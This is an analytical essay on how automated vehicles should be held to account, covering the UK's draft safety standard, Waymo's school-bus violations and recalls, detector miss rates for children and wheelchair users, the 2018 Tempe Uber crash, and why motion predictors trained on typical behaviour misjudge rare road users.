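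The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposed holding the cars to the standard of careful and competent drivers, not a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms and that adopting one would delay the cars. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had objected that equivalence was unambitious for such capable machines. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), there are ten draft principles, the consultation closed on 9 September, and the government expects the whole regime to be in force in the second half of 2027. The subjects of the principles include protecting vulnerable road users, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably around others, according to the industry body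 ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

The department says a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It proposes testing vehicles for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other people. It reasons that if each vehicle shows the behaviours of a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. That follows only for situations like those in the tests. A car could pass every test with pedestrians who walk forwards and still misjudge one who travels backwards.

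The department cites averages as its evidence on present performance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. This is a large benefit, but an average does not show whether wheelchair users share in it.

International rules are moving in the same direction. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has developed a regulation on automated driving systems. According to the Department for Transport, it would require these systems to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Manufacturers would also need a structured safety case backed by evidence, and a safety management system that includes monitoring and reporting on their vehicles in service. In its June consultation, the department said the regulation had not yet been adopted and expected it to come into force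 in early 2027 if adopted.

A standard based on human drivers is poorly suited to machines that can do better. Suppose the car approaching the parked van reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of one second. Starting at 20 mph, it would have slowed to about 5 mph by the time it reached the woman, whereas the human driver would have hit her at full speed. If the law excuses any collision a careful human could not have avoided, it would also excuse a machine that hit her at 20 mph when it could have braked much sooner.

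On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries (Education Week, 2026). Waymo said that the child had come out from behind a tall vehicle, that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Those figures concern how well the car reacted, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution so close to a school. English judges would recognise that as the question in *O'Connor*, because 17 mph may have been too fast before the child appeared, however quickly the car then braked.

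The warnings about hindsight also apply less strongly to a developer. Lord Justice Laws was protecting a bus driver who had moments to decide. Engineers decide months ahead how fast a car should pass a parked van, so they have time for the fine considerations that he thought it unfair to expect of a driver.

### A duty of care for a computer driver

Someone injured by an automated vehicle in the United States can sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, but will usually need expert evidence about what was wrong with the design, which is expensive when the design is a large learned system. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, proposed a simpler route in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They would hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one and make the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. A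 court would compare what the car did with what a reasonable human driver would have done in its place, without examining the code.

People whose conduct is rare would benefit mainly because the court would judge each encounter separately. A manufacturer could not answer a wheelchair user's claim by showing that its cars injure fewer pedestrians overall, just as a man who has driven safely for thirty years is still liable if he injures a cyclist he failed to notice.

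A weakness of the proposal, as of any standard based on human performance, is that it requires nothing of the machine where a human would also have failed. Product liability could fill part of that gap, because it lets a claimant argue that a safer design was available. It is probably best to use both, with the comparison to a human driver as a minimum.

### The school-bus rule

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that, according to NHTSA, all 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a stopped school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers must wait for as long as the bus driver's signal lasts, even if no child appears, so they do not have to estimate whether a child will run into the road.

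This rule should be easy for a machine to follow, because a flashing light is easier to recognise than a child's intentions. Waymo's cars still broke it repeatedly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It halted, then drove around the front of the bus, past children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The point about visibility is reasonable if it is accurate, but keeping a safe distance does not excuse passing the bus, because the rule requires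 vehicles to stop even when the driver thinks it is safe to pass.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its software includes features that keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted others' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was impeding the bus and drive on to clear the way. The software let this concern outweigh the duty to remain stopped, which was absolute. Waymo changed the software so that the cars would no longer prioritise moving out of the way when they should remain stationary. It installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

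In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the school district's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, and the lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working". That conclusion was premature, because the cars involved may not yet have had the updates. According to NewsNation, the latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the software.

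Later events supported the district. Education Week reported that the district had documented 23 violations by late January. A district official quoted in testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. After the test, the official said, "they had another two or three violations".

One of the January incidents had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and was the first vehicle to do so. Its software then asked a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was there to catch the car's mistakes, wrongly answered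 "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a formal review of whether a recall remedy worked, not a finding that it failed. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The published Austin figures do not show that pattern, since 19 of the first 23 violations came before the fix was complete. NHTSA must be relying on later incidents, incidents elsewhere or a different way of counting. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check, because the agency has kept the totals confidential. The same blog quotes Waymo's response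 that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has "received no citations since March".

Human drivers often break this rule too. Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo's 23 violations are a tiny share of the city's total, but that share doesn't show how often its cars pass the stopped school buses they meet. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses they met. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested that number for every vehicle. Even a favourable rate would only show that the cars did better than drivers in general, including the thousands who ignore the stop arm, whereas a careful and competent driver stops every time.

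### Whether one car's experience counts as notice to the fleet

The transport official who gave School Transportation News the Austin figures said there were 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the district brought in a camera enforcement company. He attributed the later fall to fewer repeat offenders. Only the driver who gets a ticket learns from it. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so one could treat the whole fleet as one driver with 19 violations in a few months.

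The intuition behind fleet-wide notice is that if one car mishandles a situation, others with the same software probably will too. The company records what its cars do and can change all of them at once. So once one car has failed, the company knows, or ought to know, that the others are likely to fail the same way, and it can no longer call the next such failure unforeseeable. The courts' dispute about notice of a pedestrian's disability concerned what one person could tell about another at the time, whereas the company accumulates and keeps knowledge from millions of encounters.

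NHTSA reasoned in much the same way when a single media report led it to open its first investigation. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so the agency correctly judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

One objection is that a company doesn't know everything its cars record, because nobody can watch two million miles of driving a week. Waymo's own chronology suggests how long it takes to find a fault from recordings. Its monitoring picked up an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Engineers identified the fault only in October, after the rate of such events had risen. The company decided on a fix on 30 October, 38 days after that first event, and finished installing it 18 days later. It would be harsh to say that Waymo had notice of a software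 fault on 22 September, but it certainly did by late October, and its cars were still carrying passengers past schools while the fix was pending.

Another objection is that the doctrine would punish companies that keep good records, since a company that looked for fewer failures would know of fewer. The law already addresses this through constructive notice, which treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company would have found out. The monitoring duties in the UN regulation would help a court decide what that is.

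Companies can also fairly say that a hurried fix could introduce another fault, since the school-bus fault arrived in a software update. This is a good reason to test a fix before installing it, but it does not explain why the cars should keep driving near school buses in the meantime. The company could keep them away at the hours when children travel. Austin's lawyers asked it to do so from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

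The hardest problem is deciding how similar two failures must be for one to count as warning of the other. The Atlanta car came out of a side street and the Austin cars were mostly on the main road, but a court would surely treat both as the same kind of failure. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they did not always stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Described broadly, this is the same as the school-bus failure, since in both cases a car stops as the law requires and then leaves before it may. If the two faults share a cause in the software, the school-bus failures gave Waymo more than a year's warning, but otherwise they would have told its engineers very little about how the cars respond to police signals.

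## How well machines detect children, cyclists and wheelchair users

Published research can also put a developer on notice that its system may have a fault. If independent tests show that detectors often miss children, the developer ought to check whether its own system does too. Researchers have run such tests for children and for some aspects of posture. There is much less evidence about wheelchair users, and the most often repeated piece of it is an anecdote.

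### What a miss rate counts

Tests of detectors mostly use still photographs, so they can reveal that software missed a person or gave her the wrong label, but not that it misjudged her motion. Human annotators first draw a box around every pedestrian in the photographs. The detector then draws its own boxes, each with a confidence score, and a pedestrian counts as detected if one of those boxes matches the annotators' box closely enough. Usually the area that the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. If TP is the number of people detected and FN the number missed, then

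miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN).

A detector that finds 150 of the 200 children in a set of photographs has a miss rate of 25%.

This measure counts a wrong label as a missed detection. If the detector draws a perfect box around a wheelchair user but labels it "bicycle", a test of pedestrian detection counts her as missed, although the car would still have detected an object there.

The miss rate also depends heavily on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a detector called ALFNet at several confidence cut-offs. It missed 7% of pedestrians when they kept every detection and 61% when they kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.75. A low cut-off lets in more false alarms, which the miss rate doesn't count and which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Miss rates from different studies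 are therefore hard to compare. The gap between two groups is more informative, provided the same detector was tested on both with the same settings.

### Children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street photographs from four datasets. Two annotators independently judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was a child or an adult, and a third person settled disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels, of which only 591 were for children. Four of the detectors look for many kinds of object, and the other four (the last four in the table) specialise in pedestrians. The revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), gives these miss rates:

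| Detector | Adults | Children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

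Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because children are smaller and fill fewer pixels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brandao, which also found that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

The average gap understates the problem with the better detectors. PRNet detected both adults and children poorly. Cascade R-CNN missed about one adult in twenty but more than one child in four, five times the adult rate. Because children make up just 3% of the labels, its overall miss rate works out at under 6%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice the gap.

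The average miss rate for adults rose from 18.80% by day to 37.72% at night, and for children from 41.25% to 63.20%, so the gap widened from 22.45 points to 25.48. This is weak evidence that darkness widens the gap, because the night figures include only about 70 children, and a miss rate measured on so few is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The gap grew with five of the detectors and shrank with the other three, which were already missing more than 60% of adults in the dark. The rise in children's miss rate at night is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

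The overall gap of 20.14 points between children and adults is smaller than the gap by day (22 points) or at night (25 points). This seems to be because about an eighth of the children appear in night photographs, compared with roughly a quarter of the adults, so the adults' average includes more of the difficult conditions. The separate day and night figures are fairer because they compare children with adults in similar light.

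All these numbers come from fairly easy cases. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. They would have left out a child stepping out from between parked cars, at least until most of her was in view.

The 2023 version's widely reported result was that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by 7.52 percentage points. The researchers have since replaced that figure with an average difference of 0.44 points in the other direction, which is not statistically significant. In the revision, detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. The age gap was 19.67 points in the first version and barely changed in the revision, which is a reason to trust it more.

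The revision does not settle whether detection varies with skin tone. Only one of the four datasets had skin-tone labels, and it included 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

### Posture and hidden legs

Posture is more relevant to unusual behaviour than age is, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues had far more data on it, covering 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Each pedestrian already had 17 marked points, such as knees, elbows and ears, and a label for the direction the body faced. The researchers used these to calculate whether a person's legs were straight and together, whether an elbow was sharply bent, and which joints were out of sight. They then ran eight detectors, including some that Li and colleagues had used.

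With a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. They missed people with straight legs held together more often than people with bent or parted legs, by 6.8 percentage points. The researchers take most of the straight-legged group to be standing still, for instance while waiting to cross. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). This matters because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

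The miss rate rose most when the legs were hidden. It was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears or nose. One would expect this pattern for people behind a parked car, which hides the legs and leaves the head showing.

Size does not explain these results. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, and every difference remained in the same direction. The detector mattered a good deal, however. The version of Cascade R-CNN in this study missed 5.6% of pedestrians at the same cut-off, and its miss rate was only 1.7 points higher for those with straight legs.

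The study did not identify wheelchair users, so its findings may not all apply to the woman in the wheelchair. She sits with bent knees and probably bent elbows, both of which the detectors handled better, but a bent knee looks quite different on a seated person than on a walking one. The result about hidden legs seems more likely to carry over. The van covers her legs as she comes out from behind it, and because she is seated, it hides more of her than it would of a standing adult.

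The detectors did not always do worst on the least common cases. Only a quarter of the pedestrians had a sharply bent elbow, yet the miss rate for them was 4.9 percentage points lower than for the others. Views from behind were slightly rarer than views from the side, but pedestrians were easiest to detect from behind.

### Cyclists

These pedestrian figures can't be applied to cyclists. *PMMA* (2026), a paper from Polytechnique Montréal, notes in its review of driving datasets that they generally treat cyclists as a separate category from cars and pedestrians. The finding about side views may even be reversed for cyclists, since a bicycle shows both wheels from the side and very little of itself from the front.

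A single category for cyclists has the same weakness as one for pedestrians. It can cover a racing bicycle, a cargo bicycle with two children in the front, and a recumbent whose rider's head is level with a car's bonnet. A detector could miss every recumbent and still score well on cyclists as a whole, so a test has to count unusual bicycles separately.

Labels are also less stable for cyclists than for most people, because a cyclist who gets off and pushes becomes a pedestrian with a bicycle. A detector that has to choose one label may keep labelling her a cyclist, and the next stage of the software may then predict that she will move at a cyclist's speed. *Outlier bias*, an abstract about AI and kerb ramps, lists three groups that machine-learning systems have failed to "see" or comprehend: people walking with bicycles, wheelchair riders and people walking with service animals.

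The abstract distinguishes such failures from systematic bias against a group. It uses "outlier bias" for the harm that arises when AI cannot handle context and exceptions. Li and colleagues could measure the gap for children because annotators can apply the label "child" consistently. People who are unusual in many different ways do not form such a group, so a comparison between groups may never reveal the harm to them.

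### Wheelchair users

Calculating a miss rate for wheelchair users requires street images in which wheelchair users are labelled. According to *PMMA*, the main driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. More specialised datasets exist, but each meets only part of the need.

The Mobility Aid dataset has more than 17,000 images with depth data. It distinguishes people in wheelchairs, people pushing someone in a wheelchair, people with crutches and people with walking frames. However, the images come from hospitals and other indoor settings, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). The same paper describes software that finds people and mobility aids separately in a collection of 5,819 images, then pairs them by proximity. This could fail on a crowded pavement, where the person nearest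 to a wheelchair may not be its user.

X-World contains wheelchairs and canes on simulated streets. A simulator can produce as many wheelchair users as a developer wants, but they move only in ways its programmers thought of. When *PMMA* appeared in February 2026, its researchers knew of no public dataset that showed people with a range of mobility aids in real outdoor conditions and supported both detection and tracking. They built theirs to fill that gap.

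In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (November 2026) tried to identify the type of wheelchair in an image, to help automated vehicles accommodate wheelchair users. They noted that earlier datasets label only the presence of a wheelchair, although wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and the user or their belongings can hide the distinguishing parts. They trained several models and tested them on 467 new images. The conventional image networks did well on clear images but worse on strongly blurred ones. The study tested only labelling, so its results don't show how often a car would fail to notice a wheelchair at all.

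Even perfectly labelled still images would not show what is unusual about the woman in the road. In a single photograph, a person pushing herself backwards towards the camera looks like a person rolling away from it. A test would need video of people who travel this way, and software that follows each person from one frame to the next.

### The friend who travels backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described one such trial. She is the source of the often-repeated story that driving software chose to run over a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards.

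In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Treviranus wrote about a friend with cerebral palsy, whom she calls Adam. He pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk, and cranes his neck to see where he is going. Well-meaning pedestrians sometimes grab his chair at a junction, turn it round and push him back to the pavement. Treviranus thought machines were unlikely to understand him any better. This was a prediction about driving software, and the article does not report a test.

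In *We Count*, a talk given during the Covid pandemic, Jutta Treviranus said that in 2015 she had tested several models for guiding automated vehicles through junctions. The test involved a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. All the models would have driven the vehicle through the junction and hit her. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at junctions. When she did, the models produced the same result with greater confidence. In a 2026 podcast episode, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus*, she added that a transport ministry had asked for the trial and that some developers had deliberately over-represented wheelchair users in the new data.

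Treviranus's accounts agree on the main points but differ in some details. She dates the test to 2015 in the talk and to 2013 in the podcast. The friend is a man in the article and a woman in the later versions, though Treviranus may know two people who travel this way. She does not name the models or say how many clips she used or how much the confidence rose. Such discrepancies are normal when someone recalls an event from years ago, and they are not a good reason to doubt that it happened. Still, it is an anecdote about early software. She says in the podcast that the systems have since "progressed a bit", although she believes they have not dealt with this problem.

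Other people have made a more important change to the story. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, rightly calls the evidence anecdotal, but adds that the system "failed to recognize her as a person", citing a 2018 blog post by Treviranus. Neither the talk nor the podcast includes that detail. In both, Treviranus says that the data had raised the models' confidence that people in wheelchairs move forward. The models could have applied that prediction to her friend only if they had recognised someone in a wheelchair. If Treviranus is right about the cause, detection worked and the models misjudged the motion, so a better detector would not have helped.

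### Research detectors and real cars

A developer could object, with good reason, that none of this describes a driverless taxi. Li and colleagues tested models first published between 2015 and 2021, all of which used single camera images. Many driverless cars also carry lidar and radar, and their software was trained on far more driving.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it should remove much of the difference in detection between day and night. It also detects a solid object and measures its distance whether or not the software can classify it, so a car that brakes for anything solid in its path does not have to recognise a wheelchair to brake for it.

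A car also gets many chances to detect the same person, but those chances are not independent. A child who is small, side-on and half hidden in one frame is still all three a tenth of a second later. If a detector misses a child in 44% of images, the chance of missing her ten times in a row would be about one in 3,700 if each image were independent. The real chance must be higher, and nobody can work it out from still photographs.

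The known facts about individual incidents fit the objection. Waymo says that its car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 had detected her and braked hard. So it would be wrong to conclude from the table above that driverless taxis miss two children in five.

But the extra sensors help less with correcting wrong labels. A car that detects a small pedestrian without recognising that she is a child cannot give her the extra care that German law, for example, requires around children. Li and colleagues' test does not measure this failure, because a detector passes if it finds the person, even if it does not recognise her as a child. Lidar alone also does not show which way a person in a wheelchair will go next.

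The research is best read as a list of things for developers to check. Several detectors with different designs had trouble detecting children, people seen from the side and people whose legs were hidden. A company whose sensors have overcome these problems could show this by publishing its complete system's miss rate for each group.

### Deaths and crash records

Human drivers are the baseline for comparison, and their record with wheelchair users is poor. Police reports often do not mention that a victim was using a wheelchair, according to CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015), so researchers can't simply count the deaths. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated them by capture–recapture, which infers a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. If one list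 has 60 deaths, another has 50 and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. This simple form of the method assumes that deaths on one list are no more likely than others to appear on the second. If prominent cases tend to reach both, the estimate is too low.

Researchers estimated that 2.07 of every 100,000 pedestrians who used wheelchairs died in road crashes each year from 2006 to 2012 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.54). CMAP's *Study examines the risk of road crash mortality for wheelchair users*, a summary from a planning agency in Illinois, reports that this rate was 36% higher than the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. Almost half of the fatal crashes happened at intersections, and in 47.5% of those the wheelchair user was in a crosswalk, where drivers should expect pedestrians.

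The rate is per person, so if wheelchair users make fewer trips along roads than other people, their risk on each trip is more than 36% higher. CityLab also reports that in over 75% of the crashes there was no record of the driver braking or steering to avoid the collision. Those drivers may not have seen the person in time, but without the same figure for other pedestrians, this does not show that drivers are worse at noticing wheelchairs.

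Machines could do better than this, and Waymo's figure for pedestrian injury crashes suggests that they already do for pedestrians in general. Comparable figures for human drivers can be broken down by age, as *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* does with federal crash data. Breaking them down by disability is much harder if the police do not record that the victim used a wheelchair.

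The same study found that the federal data miss about 37% of cyclists' non-fatal injuries, compared with about 16% of pedestrians'. If a driverless fleet injured cyclists as often as human drivers do and reported every case, its injury rate would look 59% higher than theirs unless analysts corrected for the injuries missing from the federal data.

Deaths are also too rare to reveal whether driverless cars are poor at detecting wheelchair users. In a city with 5,000 wheelchair users, Kraemer and Benton's rate implies about one death every ten years from all traffic, and driverless cars may be a small part of that traffic. Operators of driverless cars don't have to wait for crashes, because the cars also record the wheelchair users they pass safely. Those recordings would show how early the software detected each person and how it labelled them.

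## Why learning from typical behaviour predicts rare behaviour badly

Treviranus explains the result of her trial by saying that software can detect a wheelchair user and still wrongly predict which way that person will move. The error comes partly from how developers train predictors and partly from how the software handles predictions or observations that look unlikely.

### Training on an average

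Developers train a motion predictor to reduce its average error across recorded traffic. In the simplest version, every encounter counts equally, so a behaviour influences the predictor roughly in proportion to how often it occurs.

Suppose that people who move in some permitted but unusual way make up 0.2% of encounters. The predictor gets 40% of them wrong, and 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

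0.002 × 40% + 0.998 × 1% = 1.078%.

Cutting the group's error from 40% to 20% would lower the overall rate by 0.04 percentage points. Cutting everyone else's error from 1% to 0.95% would lower it by 0.05 points, so a team choosing between the two by overall rate would choose the second. Even if the second change also raised the group's error from 40% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by about 0.01 points, and the change would look like an improvement.

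The two aims need not conflict. A large model can often improve on both, given enough examples. But it cannot do so where the rare case and the common case look the same at the moment of prediction. Suppose that 99 of every 100 wheelchair users in the data roll the way they face, and that the predictor has only a single image to go on. At half a metre a second, each person will be 1.5 metres away after three seconds, nearly always in front of where she started and occasionally behind. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is

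0.99 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.47 metres

in front. For the woman who pushes herself backwards it is wrong by 2.97 metres, although no other single forecast would score better in training. If the developer now adds recordings of wheelchair users who nearly all roll forwards, so that the share rises to 999 in 1,000, the forecast moves to 1.497 metres. That would account for the greater confidence that Treviranus reports from her second trial.

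A predictor that also uses her recent track should do much better.

Average error is also a poor guide to whether a model has learned how people behave. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) checked whether three learned models of motorway driving reproduced driver behaviour such as changing lanes to let a car join from a slip road. It concluded that simple error figures were inadequate for judging such models.

There is some direct evidence that training on ordinary driving transfers badly to rare scenes. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 clips of unusual situations from four American cities and trained the same planner on two sets of data. The planner scored 52.63 out of 100 on the unusual scenes when trained on NAVSIM, a collection of mostly ordinary driving, and 64.98 when trained on unusual scenes. The two collections also used different sensors, so rarity may not explain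 the whole gap.

### Paths, labels and filters

A predictor usually passes only a few paths per person to the planner, which has to check its own plan against each one many times a second. If the woman is at the kerb, the predictor might give a 60% probability to her waiting, 25% to her crossing ahead, 13% to her continuing along the pavement and 2% to her coming out backwards into the lane. If it then keeps the top three paths and rescales their probabilities to total 100%, the probability of her coming out backwards becomes zero.

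A 2% chance can be enough to change a plan. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built a planner for a small drone flying near people that rejected plans with more than a 1% chance of collision. A car with that threshold would leave room for the woman if the predictor included the fourth path in its forecast, and would drive straight on if it did not. But keeping every path may leave a robot unable to move, because the forecast would put some probability almost everywhere. A predictor could instead keep an unlikely path whenever that path crosses the car's own.

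Some systems also use the label that the perception software gives a person to choose how to predict her motion. If the software labels the woman a cyclist, the system may predict that she will travel along the lane with the traffic. If it labels her an unknown object, the system may predict that she will stay where she is. "Pedestrian" is the best of the usual labels, but a model of pedestrians is learned mostly from people who walk in the direction they face.

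Filters can remove the evidence that would correct these predictions. Sensors produce false readings, so tracking software smooths each person's path and discounts measurements that don't fit, which may include her first short pushes out from the kerb. Engineers clean training data for similar reasons. A script that deletes any track in which a person faces opposite to the direction they are moving would catch many annotation mistakes, but it would also delete her track. Moura asks for "more inclusive processes for the determination of outlying data", which here would mean having a person look at the track before the script deletes it.

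Even a search for rare scenes can filter out the ones that matter. Huang and colleagues kept a clip only if the unusual person or event made the recording car change its behaviour, for example by braking. This sensibly excludes oddities with no bearing on driving, but it would also exclude a clip in which the car should have reacted to someone and didn't, which is the failure a developer most needs to find.

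### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving at about 44 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

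| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
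| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors picked her up at about 350 feet and tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then assumed a goal based on the new label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, and an unknown object to stay put. A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road.

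The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label alone might not have saved her, because the software assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Yet Uber had good reason to expect these crossings. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained operators to watch for them.

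A one-second delay before emergency braking made things worse. Uber had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and by the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid the pedestrian within its braking limit. Its design ruled out hard braking merely to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert, began to slow gradually, and hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

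The crossing was not clearly lawful, and the NTSB concluded that the woman had violated Arizona's statutes. The state forbids people to cross between adjacent intersections with working signals except in a marked crosswalk. Elsewhere, anyone who crosses outside a crosswalk must give way to vehicles. The case therefore shows how an assumption about people can fail, but it is not an example of permitted conduct. The assumption would have been just as wrong about lawful pedestrians, because the second rule implies that people may cross away from crosswalks on some roads if they give way.

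Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to consider crossings away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph. Keeping the history should help the wheelchair user too. Her label may well keep changing as she comes out from behind the parked van, but her recorded positions would still show her moving into the lane.

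### When a good reason looks like a mistake

Some predictors start from what a person is trying to do. They assume that she is approximately rational, meaning that she usually, but not always, chooses the action that best serves her goal. In the version that Fisac and colleagues used, the probability of an action u is

P(u) = e^(β × Q(u)) ÷ the sum of e^(β × Q) over all available actions.

Q(u) measures how well the action serves the goal attributed to her in the model. She almost always takes the best action when β is large and chooses at random when β is zero. Researchers have commonly described a person who chooses at random as "irrational".

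The assumption that people act for reasons is sound enough, but the model includes only some of those reasons. If its idea of an efficient journey comes from wheelchair users who push their wheels with their arms, pushing backwards with the feet will score badly, even though it takes the least effort for a woman whose legs are stronger than her arms. A cyclist who rides in the middle of the lane to stay clear of car doors will seem to be steering badly if the model doesn't account for doors. Research on vehicles has shaped much of this work. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a long review, defines social interaction on the road partly as an effort "to maximize benefits and minimize costs", and leaves pedestrians and cyclists to other reviews.

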